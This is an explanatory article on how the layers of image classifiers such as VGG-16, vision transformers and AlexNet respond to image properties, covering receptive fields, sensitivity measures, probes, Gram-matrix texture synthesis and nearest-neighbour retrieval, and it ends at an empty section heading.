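# What image properties the layers of an image classifier respond to, and how to test it

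## Layers, receptive fields and what it means to respond to a change

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in a series of steps called layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous step into a new list of numbers, using constants called weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled pictures until the network's answers are mostly right. Experiments suggest that shallow layers, the ones near the input picture, respond mostly to fine-scale properties such as edges, colour and grain, while deep layers, near the answer, respond to large-scale patterns and to the category of the object. However, "respond" can mean several things, and two experiments that use different meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about the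 same layer.

### From pixels to a category

A digital picture is an array of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. These numbers are the input to VGG-16, a network from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). Its regular design makes it a convenient example.

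Most of the layers in VGG-16 are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Suppose a grey picture has four identical rows with pixel values 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, 9, where higher values are brighter, and each row of a 3×3 filter is −1, 0, 1. At each position, the result is three times the pixel value in the right column beneath the filter minus the value in the left column, or 3 × (right − left). This is 3 × (9 − 2) = 21 over columns 1 to 3 and columns 2 to 4, and 0 at the other two horizontal positions, where all the pixels are equally bright. The output is two rows of 21, 21, 0, 0, and the 21s mark the vertical edge. Each number in the output is an activation, and the part of the layer that produces it is a unit.

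Rectification then replaces every negative number with zero. An edge running from bright to dark would have given −21, which rectification turns into 0, so this filter's units respond only to edges of one polarity. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one convolution with a larger filter.

Pooling then shrinks the grid. VGG-16 uses max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each 2×2 block, so the two rows of 21, 21, 0, 0 become the single row 21, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, each row of the picture reads 2, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9. The convolution then gives 21, 0, 0, 0, and pooling gives 21, 0, as before. If the original edge moves one pixel to the right instead, the convolution gives 0, 21, 21, 0 and pooling gives 21, 21. Pooling therefore removes the effect of some small shifts, but not all.

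A real layer applies many filters, and the output of each filter forms its own grid, called a channel. Each filter in a later layer takes input from every channel of the previous layer, so it can combine a vertical edge in one place with a horizontal edge beside it and respond to a corner. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with five pooling steps among them. Its readout has three fully connected layers, in which every unit has a weight for every number in the previous layer. The last of these layers produces 1,000 scores, one per category, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities.

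### How much of the picture can affect a unit

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input picture that can affect its activation. In a convolutional network its width follows from two properties of each layer: the filter width $k_l$ and the stride $s_l$, which is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Write $r_l$ for the width of the receptive field after layer $l$, and $j_l$ for the spacing, in input pixels, between neighbouring units. Then

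$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = s_l\, j_{l-1},$$

starting from $r_0 = 1$ and $j_0 = 1$. The reasoning is short. A filter $k_l$ units wide reaches $k_l - 1$ units beyond the first one, and each of those steps covers $j_{l-1}$ pixels of the picture.

In VGG-16, every convolution has width 3 and stride 1, and every pooling step has width 2 and stride 2. The first two convolutions widen the receptive field from 1 pixel to 3 and then to 5. The first pooling step widens it to 6 and doubles the spacing between neighboring units to 2 pixels. The next two convolutions therefore add 2 × 2 = 4 pixels each, widening the field to 10 and then 14, and the second pooling step adds 2, making it 16. The receptive fields of later layers can be calculated in the same way.

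| Pooling step | Convolutions since the previous step | Grid of units | Channels | Spacing (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 56 × 56 | 128 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 28 × 28 | 256 | 8 | 44 |
| 4 | 3 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 16 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 32 | 212 |

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, get the same 212 pixels with an equivalent formula. They also give 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, both wider than the whole picture. These networks are deeper and have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.

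The receptive field sets the maximum scale of pattern that a unit can respond to. A unit in the first pooling layer of VGG-16 has a receptive field only 6 pixels wide, so it can't respond to the arrangement of eyes and nose in a dog's face 80 pixels across. The receptive field sets no minimum scale, so a unit with a 212-pixel field might respond to the face or to the grain of the fur. The recursion is enough to explain why shallow layers are limited to fine detail, but it doesn't determine what deep layers respond to.

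The size of a receptive field overstates the region that has much influence on a unit, because the pixels in the field do not count equally. Consider three convolutions of width 3 along a single row of pixels. The field is 7 pixels wide, and the number of routes from each pixel to the output unit is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed for simplified networks that influence falls away from the centre roughly along a bell curve. The region with non-negligible influence, which they call the effective receptive field, grows with the square root of the number of layers. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective field takes up a smaller share of it as layers are added.

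The proof relies on assumptions that don't hold in trained networks, such as weights being unrelated to the input, so the measurements matter more. Luo and colleagues studied a network for labelling street scenes whose units had a theoretical field of 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it, so most of the theoretical field still had little influence.

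In a vision transformer, the theoretical receptive field covers the whole picture from the first self-attention layer instead of widening gradually. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches, for instance 16 pixels wide, turn each patch into a list of numbers by weighted sums, and add a code for the patch's position. Each layer then applies self-attention, which updates the list for every patch with a weighted average over all the patches, using weights computed from how well the lists match. An extra list, the class token, goes through the same steps and supplies the final answer. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that some of the parallel attention operations in the lowest layers average over nearby patches and others over distant ones,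 while in the highest layers all of them draw on distant patches. When they trained large transformers on a smaller dataset, the lower layers did not learn to average over nearby patches, and the models performed much worse. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) reports that the activations for a patch depend mainly on that patch and only slightly on the rest, a pattern that Raghu and colleagues trace to skip connections.

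### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency describes the scale of what is in a picture, just as receptive fields describe the scale of a unit. Suppose a picture 224 pixels wide is covered with vertical stripes that fade smoothly between dark and bright. If there are four dark-bright cycles across the picture, each is 56 pixels wide, and the spatial frequency is low. If there are 56 cycles, each is 4 pixels wide, and the frequency is high. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns like these, at various frequencies, orientations and strengths. The low frequencies carry the broad layout of light and dark, and the high ones carry sharp edges, fine hair and grain.

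Blurring an image by replacing each pixel with the average of four neighbours in a row removes the 4-pixel stripes, because every average covers one complete cycle. The 56-pixel stripes keep about 99% of their contrast. A 6-pixel receptive field covers one and a half cycles of the fine stripes but only about a tenth of a cycle of the broad ones, which look like a gentle slope in brightness within such a small window.

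### Measuring how far a layer responds

To test whether a layer responds to blur, an experimenter can run a picture and its blurred copy through the network and compare the layer's two sets of activations. The natural measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each unit.

That distance cannot be compared directly between layers. The first pooling step of VGG-16 outputs 802,816 numbers and the fifth outputs 25,088, and more numbers tend to add up to a larger distance. The scale of the numbers is also arbitrary. If you multiply one layer's weights and biases by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, the network gives the same answers, but every distance in the first layer you changed is ten times as large.

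Sensitivity removes both problems by using the layer's own spread as the unit of measurement. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on picture $x$, and $Tx$ for the picture after the change. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{typical distance between } f_l(Tx) \text{ and } f_l(x)}{\text{typical distance between } f_l(x_1) \text{ and } f_l(x_2)},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two unrelated pictures from the same dataset. A value of 0 means that the layer is invariant to the change. A value of 1 means that the change moves the activations as far as swapping in a different picture would. Suppose an edit moves a shallow layer by 30 where unrelated pictures lie 300 apart, and moves a deep layer by 6 where unrelated pictures lie 10 apart. The raw distances make the shallow layer look five times as responsive. The sensitivities are 0.1 and 0.6, and the order reverses.

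The measure comes from *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021). Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) applied it layer by layer in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*. Both papers use squared distances, so a sensitivity of 0.1 corresponds to 0.01 on their scale. The result depends on the dataset, since a set of only cat pictures has a smaller spread than one with a thousand categories. It also depends on the size of the edit. To compare slight warping of a picture with random noise, Petrini and colleagues scaled the noise until both changed the pixels by the same average distance. Otherwise, a layer might seem more sensitive to noise only because the noise changed the pixels more.

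### Four claims that sound alike

A statement such as "this layer represents colour" can stand for any of four claims, and each has its own test.

- Colour is decodable from the layer. Train a simple readout, or probe, to recover the colour from the activations, then check it on new pictures.
- Colour accounts for much of the layer's variation. Run the prediction the other way, from the colour to the activations, and calculate the share of their total variance that it explains. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define the strength of a feature in this way.
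- The layer is sensitive to colour. Change the colour of the picture and measure how far the activations move.
- The classifier's answer depends on colour. Change the colour, or the activations that carry it, and check whether the answer changes.

An invented cat-or-dog classifier shows how much the four can differ. Its pictures vary independently in four properties, each with two equally common values: warm or cool colours, pointed or floppy ears, light from the left or right, and an animal facing left or right. The layer of interest has three units. The first gives +8 for warm colours and −8 for cool ones. The second gives +1 for pointed ears and −1 for floppy ones. The third gives +4 when the light falls on the animal's face and −4 when it falls on its back. The readout outputs "cat" whenever the second unit is positive, and its weights for the other two are zero.

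The variances of the units are 64, 1 and 16, which add up to 81. The typical distance between two unrelated pictures is the square root of twice that total, or 12.7.

| Property | Decodable? | Share of variation | Sensitivity when reversed | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | 79% | 1.26 | No |
| Ear shape | Yes | 1% | 0.16 | Yes |
| Side of the light | No | 0% | 0.63 | No |

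Colour accounts for most of the layer's variation but has no effect on the answer. Its sensitivity exceeds 1 because the edit always reverses the colour, whereas two unrelated pictures have the same colour half the time. Ear shape accounts for only 1% of the variation but determines every answer. The layer is also sensitive to the side of the light, since moving the lamp always flips the third unit. But that unit can have a value of +4 when a left-facing animal is lit from the left or when a right-facing animal is lit from the right, so no probe on this layer can identify the side of the light better than chance. The remaining 20% of the variation depends on the combination of light and pose, not on either alone.

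Decodability is the weakest of the four claims, since a property can be decodable before a network has learned anything. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained probes on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, while its weights were still random. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer. On a second set of images, probes recovered shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Even in a trained network, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, that a probe should still work, without retraining, on inputs in which the experimenter has deliberately altered the property. Meeting this standard rules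 out some accidental correlations but does not establish that the network uses the property.

The share of a layer's variation that a property explains can overstate or understate how much the network relies on that property. In an earlier study, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network got both right on new strings. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, although the output relied on both equally. In the earlier study, the researchers also pushed the activations along the direction for each feature, and reversing the network's report took a smaller push for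 the hard feature than for the easy one. For pictures of single objects, the property that explained the most variation depended on the network's design. It was colour in plain convolutional networks and shape in ResNets, though both kinds had learned to report colour, shape and texture.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that, within one network, a probe can miss information in activations that affect the answer and find it in activations that don't. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a blank background, then copied activations from its run on one picture into its run on another. In the middle layers, they copied the activations at the patch of a shape that appeared in both pictures from the two-shape picture into the one-shape picture. This changed the answer from one to two, even though probes recovered the count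 from such patches only poorly. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on those patches, but copying them no longer changed the answer. The experiment covers one network, an artificial task and 20 pairs of pictures, so it cannot show how common such mismatches are in ordinary classifiers.

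## The size of pattern that each layer's texture statistics capture

A unit's receptive field limits the size of pattern it can respond to, but doesn't show whether the trained unit responds to patterns close to that size. One way to find out is to record statistics of a layer's activations for one picture, build a second picture with the same statistics, and see which patterns the two share. Textures such as gravel, bark and woven cloth suit this method because two photographs of the same gravel differ pixel by pixel but still look like the same material. The vision researcher Béla Julesz conjectured in 1962 that statistics computed over a whole picture could completely describe a texture. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) applied that idea to the layers of VGG-19, a network similar to VGG-16 but with 16 convolutional layers instead of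 13.

### The Gram matrix

Gatys and colleagues described each layer by its Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same places. If $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$, the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions. Channel 1 responds to vertical edges, with activations 3, 0, 3, 0, and channel 2 responds to orange, with activations 2, 0, 2, 0. Then $G_{11}$ = 9 + 9 = 18, $G_{22}$ = 4 + 4 = 8, and $G_{12}$ = 6 + 6 = 12. $G_{12}$ is positive because the edges are orange. If the orange areas move into the gaps between the edges, channel 2 becomes 0, 2, 0, 2. $G_{11}$ and $G_{22}$ stay the same, but $G_{12}$ falls to 0.

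If both orange edges move to the middle of the original picture, the channels become 0, 3, 3, 0 and 0, 2, 2, 0. Every entry in the Gram matrix is the same as for the original picture, because each sum contains the same products in a different order. Rearranging the positions never changes the matrix as long as all the channels move together, so the matrix discards position.

A layer's Gram matrix still reflects how pixels are arranged inside each receptive field, because that arrangement determines the activations. The Gram matrix of a shallow layer therefore constrains a picture only within patches a few pixels wide, while that of a deep layer constrains much wider patches.

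### Building a texture from noise

Synthesis starts from a picture made of random pixels. A program passes it through the network and compares its Gram matrices with those of the original. For layer $l$, with $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions, the mismatch is

$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-\hat G^l_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat G^l$ is the matrix for the new picture. In the two-channel example, a picture with its orange areas in the gaps would have a mismatch of (12² + 12²) / (4 × 2² × 4²) = 1.125. The program adds up the mismatches for the chosen layers, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the total, and adjusts all the pixels to reduce it. It repeats this until the matrices nearly match. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

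Gatys and colleagues did this with more and more layers, starting with the first convolution alone. For the deepest layer in each set, the table gives the receptive field, computed from the recursion for receptive fields, and the number of distinct entries in the Gram matrix.

| Deepest layer matched | Receptive field (pixels) | Distinct Gram entries |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 | 2,080 |
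| Pooling step 1 | 6 | 2,080 |
| Pooling step 2 | 16 | 8,256 |
| Pooling step 3 | 52 | 32,896 |
| Pooling step 4 | 124 | 131,328 |

With the first convolution alone, the new picture had little structure and resembled random noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies as the original. Adding deeper layers made the new pictures match the original's structure at larger and larger scales. With all layers up to pooling step 4, they were almost indistinguishable from the original, and deeper layers brought no improvement. Gatys and colleagues judged this by eye. *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features* tested whether observers could tell textures generated this way from the originals, and reported that the model closely matches how textures look to people.

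The effect of scale is easier to see in an ordinary photograph, which has an overall layout as well as local detail. When Gatys and colleagues used one as the original, the result preserved small regions but jumbled their arrangement. Matching more layers preserved larger regions, which they attribute to the growth of receptive fields from layer to layer.

The number of Gram entries also grows with depth, so the deeper layers might help simply by adding more constraints. The researchers reduced the number by keeping only the 64 combinations of channels that accounted for the most variation in each of the five layers in the table. Each layer then contributed 2,080 entries, and the textures looked almost as good. The number of entries is therefore not the main reason the full model works, but this comparison used all five layers together, so it doesn't measure how much each contributed. Wide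 receptive fields aren't enough to make synthesis work either, because it failed when the researchers gave the same network random weights, which left the fields just as wide. They tested only one network design and one way of choosing random weights.

Each set of layers also included all the shallower ones, so the experiment shows what the deeper layers add to a texture but not what they would capture alone.

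The method had trouble with very regular structures such as brick walls. Keeping a row of bricks straight depends on relationships between distant parts of the picture, and the Gram matrix discards relationships that extend beyond a receptive field. Several later works, including *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016), extended the method to capture such structure.

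The network itself can also reintroduce some information about position. One original image had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near the same corner of the synthesised textures. Gatys and colleagues found that some channels, at least from the fifth convolution onwards, were active only along the borders of the image. They suggest that the zero padding VGG-19 adds around each grid causes this.

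Gram matrices from deep layers also contain information about object category. The researchers trained a linear readout on each layer's matrices to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was higher for deeper layers. At the fifth pooling step, the readout's top five answers included the correct category for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the complete network.

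A unit at VGG-19's fifth pooling step has a receptive field of 268 pixels, wider than the 224-pixel picture. One activation can therefore reflect the arrangement of a whole object, and discarding the unit's position removes much less information about layout than it would in a shallow layer. So VGG-19 may still use an object's overall layout to recognise it. Researchers later tested the roles of shape and texture separately with cue-conflict images, which use Gram matrices to put the texture of one object onto the shape of another.

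### Agreement with human texture categories

A layer's texture statistics may be enough to copy one texture convincingly without grouping different textures as people do. To test this, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, used the Describable Textures Dataset, which contains 5,640 pictures that people sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed". They computed Gram matrices at five depths in each of 12 convolutional networks. A clustering program, which had no access to the classes, then divided the pictures into 47 groups by the similarity of their matrices.

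The mutual information between the groups and the human classes measures how much knowing a picture's group reduces uncertainty about its class. A perfect match would score $\log_2 47$, or about 5.5 bits. In most networks the score rose with depth and was highest in the deepest of the five layers, but it never exceeded about 2.7 bits. At that score, as much uncertainty remains as in a choice among about seven equally likely classes.

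The rise with depth fits the synthesis results, since a honeycomb or cobweb consists of many edges spread over a wide area. But it doesn't measure scale directly, because the classes differ in much more than the size of their patterns. The low maximum shows that statistics good enough to reproduce a texture can still predict poorly which textures people group together.

Networks that better model biological vision in object recognition did no better on textures. De Paolis and colleagues compared each network's best texture score with its rating on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour. The correlation with the average rating was −0.13. With only 12 networks, a correlation would need to be above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

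### Variation across one picture

A Gram matrix adds up responses over the whole picture, so it can't show whether a feature is spread evenly or confined to one corner. *Using CNN Features to Better Understand What Makes Visual Artworks Special* (Brachmann, Barth and Redies, 2017) measures how responses vary across a picture, mainly in the first convolutional layer of AlexNet. That layer's 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, respond to colour contrasts and to edges of various orientations and spatial frequencies.

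Brachmann and colleagues scaled each picture to 512 × 512 pixels and divided the filter responses into $n \times n$ subregions. They recorded each filter's strongest response in each subregion, then scaled the 96 numbers for every subregion so that they added up to 1. Write $h_i(s)$ for the scaled response of filter $i$ in subregion $s$. The two measures are

$$P_a(n) = \operatorname{Var}_{i,s}\,[h_i(s)], \qquad P_f(n) = \operatorname{median}_i\,\operatorname{Var}_s\,[h_i(s)].$$

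$P_a$ is the variance over all filters and subregions together. To get $P_f$, you calculate the variance of each filter over the subregions and take the median of the 96 results.

In an example with two filters and two subregions, if both filters respond equally in both subregions, every scaled response is 0.5 and both measures are 0. If the responses are 0.9 and 0.1 in both subregions, $P_a$ is 0.16 but $P_f$ is still 0, because neither filter's response varies from place to place. If they are 0.9 and 0.1 in one subregion and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, both measures are 0.16. $P_a$ is therefore high when a few filters dominate, and $P_f$ is high when the balance between filters changes across the picture.

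Real pictures show the same contrasts. These are some of the values that Brachmann and colleagues give:

| Picture | $P_a(22)$, in units of 10⁻⁴ | $P_f(12)$, in units of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a lake | 9.73 | 0.24 |
| Photograph of an urban scene | 7.03 | 2.42 |
| Photograph of simple objects | 3.78 | 5.03 |
| Photograph of flowers | 1.38 | 0.23 |
| Painting by Mengs | 1.42 | 3.35 |
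| Painting by Monet | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The lake scene is nearly uniform, so few filters respond strongly anywhere and the balance hardly changes. The flowers activate many filters, but in much the same way across the whole picture. In general, $P_a$ was high for photographs of buildings, objects, urban scenes and wide landscapes, and low for plants and artworks. Artworks had a higher $P_f$ than plants. Brachmann and colleagues conclude that traditional artworks tend to be full of detail that varies from place to place.

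A classifier using only $P_a(22)$ and $P_f(12)$ distinguished 2,090 Western, Islamic and Chinese artworks from 2,199 photographs with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for always choosing the larger group. A classifier given the raw pixels of smaller copies of the images reached 72.2%. However, one of the researchers took all the photographs with the same model of camera, and the photographs covered only six kinds of subject. With photographs from ImageNet instead, the best pair of measures reached 86.1%, so the choice of photographs probably accounts for part of the 93.0%.

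The result also shows that a shallow layer can contain information about large-scale structure. Each unit responds to a patch 11 pixels wide, but the subregions for $P_f(12)$ are about 43 pixels wide, and the variance compares subregions across the whole picture. The limit on scale applies to individual units, while statistics calculated from the layer's full grid of activations can capture larger structure. Gram matrices reflect this limit because they discard the positions of the activations, which would be needed to reconstruct larger patterns.

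Researchers still use both measures. Redies, Bartho and colleagues (2025) include them in the software presented in *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research*, under the names Sparseness ($P_a$) and Variability ($P_f$).

### Self-similarity from layer to layer

A picture is self-similar if its parts resemble the whole. Low variation between subregions is closely related to self-similarity, and Brachmann and colleagues found a correlation of −0.81 between $P_f(12)$ and an earlier measure of self-similarity in the same layer. Amirshahi and Yu (2018) extended the idea to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet in *CNN Feature Similarity*.

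They added up the activations in each channel to get a profile of the whole picture, then divided the picture into four, and each quarter into four again where the grid was large enough. They compared the profile of each part with that of the larger region containing it. The comparison adds up the smaller of the two values for every channel:

$$S(h,h') = \sum_i \min(h_i,h'_i).$$

Two identical profiles score 1 if each adds up to 1. A part with the profile 0.9, 0.1 inside a region with the profile 0.5, 0.5 scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Amirshahi and Yu took the median over the parts at each level of division and combined the levels into one score per layer.

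Amirshahi and Yu compared the self-similarity of 1,621 paintings and 12 sets of photographs. In the first layer, urban scenes, wide landscapes, simple objects and portraits scored lower than lichen, clouds and plants. They attribute this to dominant edge orientations, such as the horizon in a landscape. In layers 2 to 4, building facades scored higher than urban scenes, and close-up plant patterns scored higher than wide landscapes. They attribute these differences to richer texture. Facades and plant patterns also scored higher in layer 5, which they attribute to the presence of several objects rather than one. Paintings were more self-similar on average than photographs of the same subjects, and the difference was clearest in the first layer.

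These results are weak evidence for a progression from edges to textures to objects. Facades have both more texture and more repeated objects than urban scenes, so their higher scores can't show which property a layer responds to. Amirshahi and Yu also made three rounds of division in layer 1, two in layer 2 and one in layers 3 to 5, where the grids are smaller. Differences between layers may therefore partly reflect the size of the parts.

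### Why deep layers are good at recognising textures

*Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (2015) found that the deepest layers described textures best, which may be surprising if shallow layers respond to fine detail. The researchers summarised the activations of each convolutional layer and trained a classifier to recognise textures from the summary. Accuracy improved with depth by up to 32 percentage points in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, and by up to 48 points in VGG-19.

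The comparison between the two networks suggests that textures include large patterns, whereas this objection assumes they consist only of fine detail. VGG-19 needed 13 convolutions to match the accuracy that VGG-M reached with five, but the receptive fields after those convolutions are similar, at 156 pixels in VGG-19 and 139 in VGG-M. The networks differ in other ways, but we would expect them to match at similar receptive field sizes if recognising textures depends on large patterns.

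People also use large patterns to compare textures. In *Perceptual Texture Similarity Estimation*, Dong, Dong and Chantler tested 51 hand-designed sets of texture features against human judgements of similarity. None of the sets predicted the judgements well, and few could capture irregular structure extending over 20 pixels or more. Two experiments with human observers indicated that such structure provides important cues. Features from two trained networks outperformed the hand-designed sets, even all 51 combined. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the large areas that the top convolutional and first fully connected layers cover, and to the large number of filters.

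Gajic, Vazquez and Baldrich (2017), in *Evaluation of Deep Image Descriptors for Texture Retrieval*, nevertheless doubted that the deepest layer describes texture best, and questioned whether classification was the right test. They chose one picture from each of the 47 classes in the Describable Textures Dataset. For each of VGG-M's five convolutional layers, they retrieved the five pictures whose activations, summarised as in the classification study, were closest to the chosen picture's. Ten people saw the five sets in random order and marked at least one as good and one as bad.

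Layers 2 and 3 did best overall, and layer 5 did worst. Layer 1 received as many good votes as bad ones. The results varied between pictures. For one picture, all ten people rated layers 2 and 3 good, and nine rated layer 1 bad. For another, seven rated layer 1 good, while nine rated layer 4 bad and eight rated layer 5 bad.

Retrieval and classification can work best with different layers because a trained classifier, like a probe, can rely on a small part of the layer's variation, while retrieval by distance depends on every difference, including differences in object shape. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clustering by de Paolis and colleagues also used distances without a trained classifier, and in most networks it matched human classes best in the deepest layer.

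The standard for a successful match may matter more. The word "dotted" applies to dots of any size, but someone looking for a close visual match might reject dots ten times as large. Gajic and colleagues observed that the results from layer 5 did not properly preserve basic properties such as scale and orientation. A layer could therefore be good at identifying the kind of pattern but poor at finding a close match.

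The retrieval study is consistent with deeper layers responding to larger patterns. Layers 2 and 3 of VGG-M, which people preferred, have receptive fields 27 and 75 pixels wide, compared with 7 pixels in layer 1, so they can already respond to fairly large patterns. But the experiment did not vary the size of the texture elements, so it can't show which pattern size made those layers successful.

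Not all deep units respond to large patterns. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained an AlexNet without human labels. For selected filters, they generated a picture that maximised the filter's response and found the nine photographs, out of a million, that activated it most strongly. Deeper filters generally seemed to capture larger textures, but some in the last convolutional layer appeared to repeat textures that earlier layers had captured. The researchers compared the filters by eye, which is an unreliable way to name what a filter responds to.

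## Which images each layer treats as alike

Texture synthesis builds a new picture to match a layer's activations. A simpler method is to search existing pictures. The experimenter records a layer's activations for every photograph in a large collection, chooses one photograph as the query, and retrieves its nearest neighbours, the photographs with the most similar activations. For a photograph of a goose on a lawn, the nearest neighbours should contain a lot of green if the layer responds mainly to colour, and should show other geese if it responds mainly to category.

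Mahaut and Baroni (2026) compared neighbours at different depths in four networks. They didn't rely only on judging the retrieved pictures by eye, but also measured properties of the pictures and counted how often neighbours shared them. In the two networks trained to classify, late layers grouped pictures by low-level properties less than early layers did, but this decline did not appear in the two networks trained with other objectives.

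### Neighbours at three depths

The two classifiers were ViT (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network). DINOv2 is also a vision transformer, but it learns without human labels. One copy of the network learns to match the output of another when the two receive differently altered versions of the same picture. The fourth network, iGPT, is a transformer that learns to predict the next pixel in a picture, row by row.

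The usual measure for this kind of search is cosine similarity. For two lists of activations $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of activations is 1 when the lists are in the same proportion, whatever their overall size. Suppose the query picture has activations (3, 4), and two other pictures have (6, 8) and (4, 3). Their cosine similarities to the query are 1 and 0.96, so the first is the nearer neighbour. By Euclidean distance the second is nearer, because it is about 1.4 from the query and the first is 5.

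For one query, Mahaut and Baroni searched 100,000 photographs for the neighbours of an image of a goose on grass. In the second layer of each network, the neighbours were lawns and various animals, with backgrounds of matching colour. In the middle layers, DINOv2's neighbours were all birds, while the other networks' still included other animals. In the second-to-last layer, every network except iGPT retrieved the right species, and the backgrounds varied slightly more.

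The neighbours of a flower image changed in a similar way across the layers. In the early layers, they had similar colours and shapes but could be fruit, butterflies or mushrooms. By the middle layers nearly all were flowers, some in different colours, and by the late layers they were flowers of the same species. iGPT again did not follow this pattern.

Such examples are easy to over-interpret. Ten pictures of geese on lawns share a species, but also a green background and an outdoor setting, and the pictures alone can't show which of these made their activations similar. The pictures DINOv2 matched to a photograph of a vodka martini tended to be taken from above, and someone looking for types of glass might miss this. People's ability to name what retrieved pictures share is also worth measuring. Some pictures don't have everyday names. Palmer, Mundhenk and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining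 neural network predictions of material strength*, got around this by matching microscope images of crystals to a collection of named textures.

### Counting shared low-level properties

For a quantitative test, Mahaut and Baroni chose edge density, colour warmth and texture complexity, which a program can calculate directly from pixels. For example, it can count the pixels where brightness changes sharply, compare the average red and blue values, and measure how irregularly brightness varies within small patches.

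For each property, the researchers formed three groups of 100 pictures, those with the highest, middling and lowest values. They found each picture's 10 nearest neighbours in a given layer and calculated the share from the same group as the picture. If 6 of the 10 neighbours of a picture in the warmest group are also in that group, its score is 60%. Pictures scattered at random would score 15.2%, well below one third, presumably because the neighbours came from a larger pool than the 300 pictures chosen for one property.

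In the early layers, all four networks scored over 48%, more than three times chance. The score then fell with depth in ViT and ConvNeXt, but not in DINOv2 or iGPT.

The same contrast appeared for each property separately, though in its early layers iGPT grouped pictures by edges and texture much less than the other networks did. Its scores for these two properties rose with depth, and by the late layers they were slightly above those of the classifiers, whose scores had fallen. Colour strongly influenced the grouping in every network, especially iGPT. DINOv2 was the steadiest, staying within 5% of its initial score until the late layers.

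Many edges and complex texture tend to occur together, so the results for the three properties aren't three independent confirmations. A photograph of gravel has both, while one of clear sky has neither, so a layer that responds to one property will tend to group pictures by the other as well. The researchers also picked the properties by hand, and the results may not extend to others, such as contrast, blur or the direction of the light.

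Low-level properties also vary with category. Geese often stand on grass, so a layer that responded only to species would still retrieve pictures with similar colours. A score above chance in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer responds to colour. Controlled modifications can separate the effects of colour and category, for instance by changing the colour of the grass but not the goose.

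A layer can also score low on a property and still contain information about it, because distances between activations depend mostly on whatever varies most in the layer. In the invented cat-or-dog classifier, a picture's neighbours would nearly always match it in colour but would match it in ear shape little more often than chance, even though every answer depended on ear shape. The neighbour test therefore supports the claim that low-level properties account for less of the similarity between pictures in a classifier's final layers, but it doesn't show that those layers discard low-level information, as Mahaut and Baroni describe them doing.

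### Counting shared names

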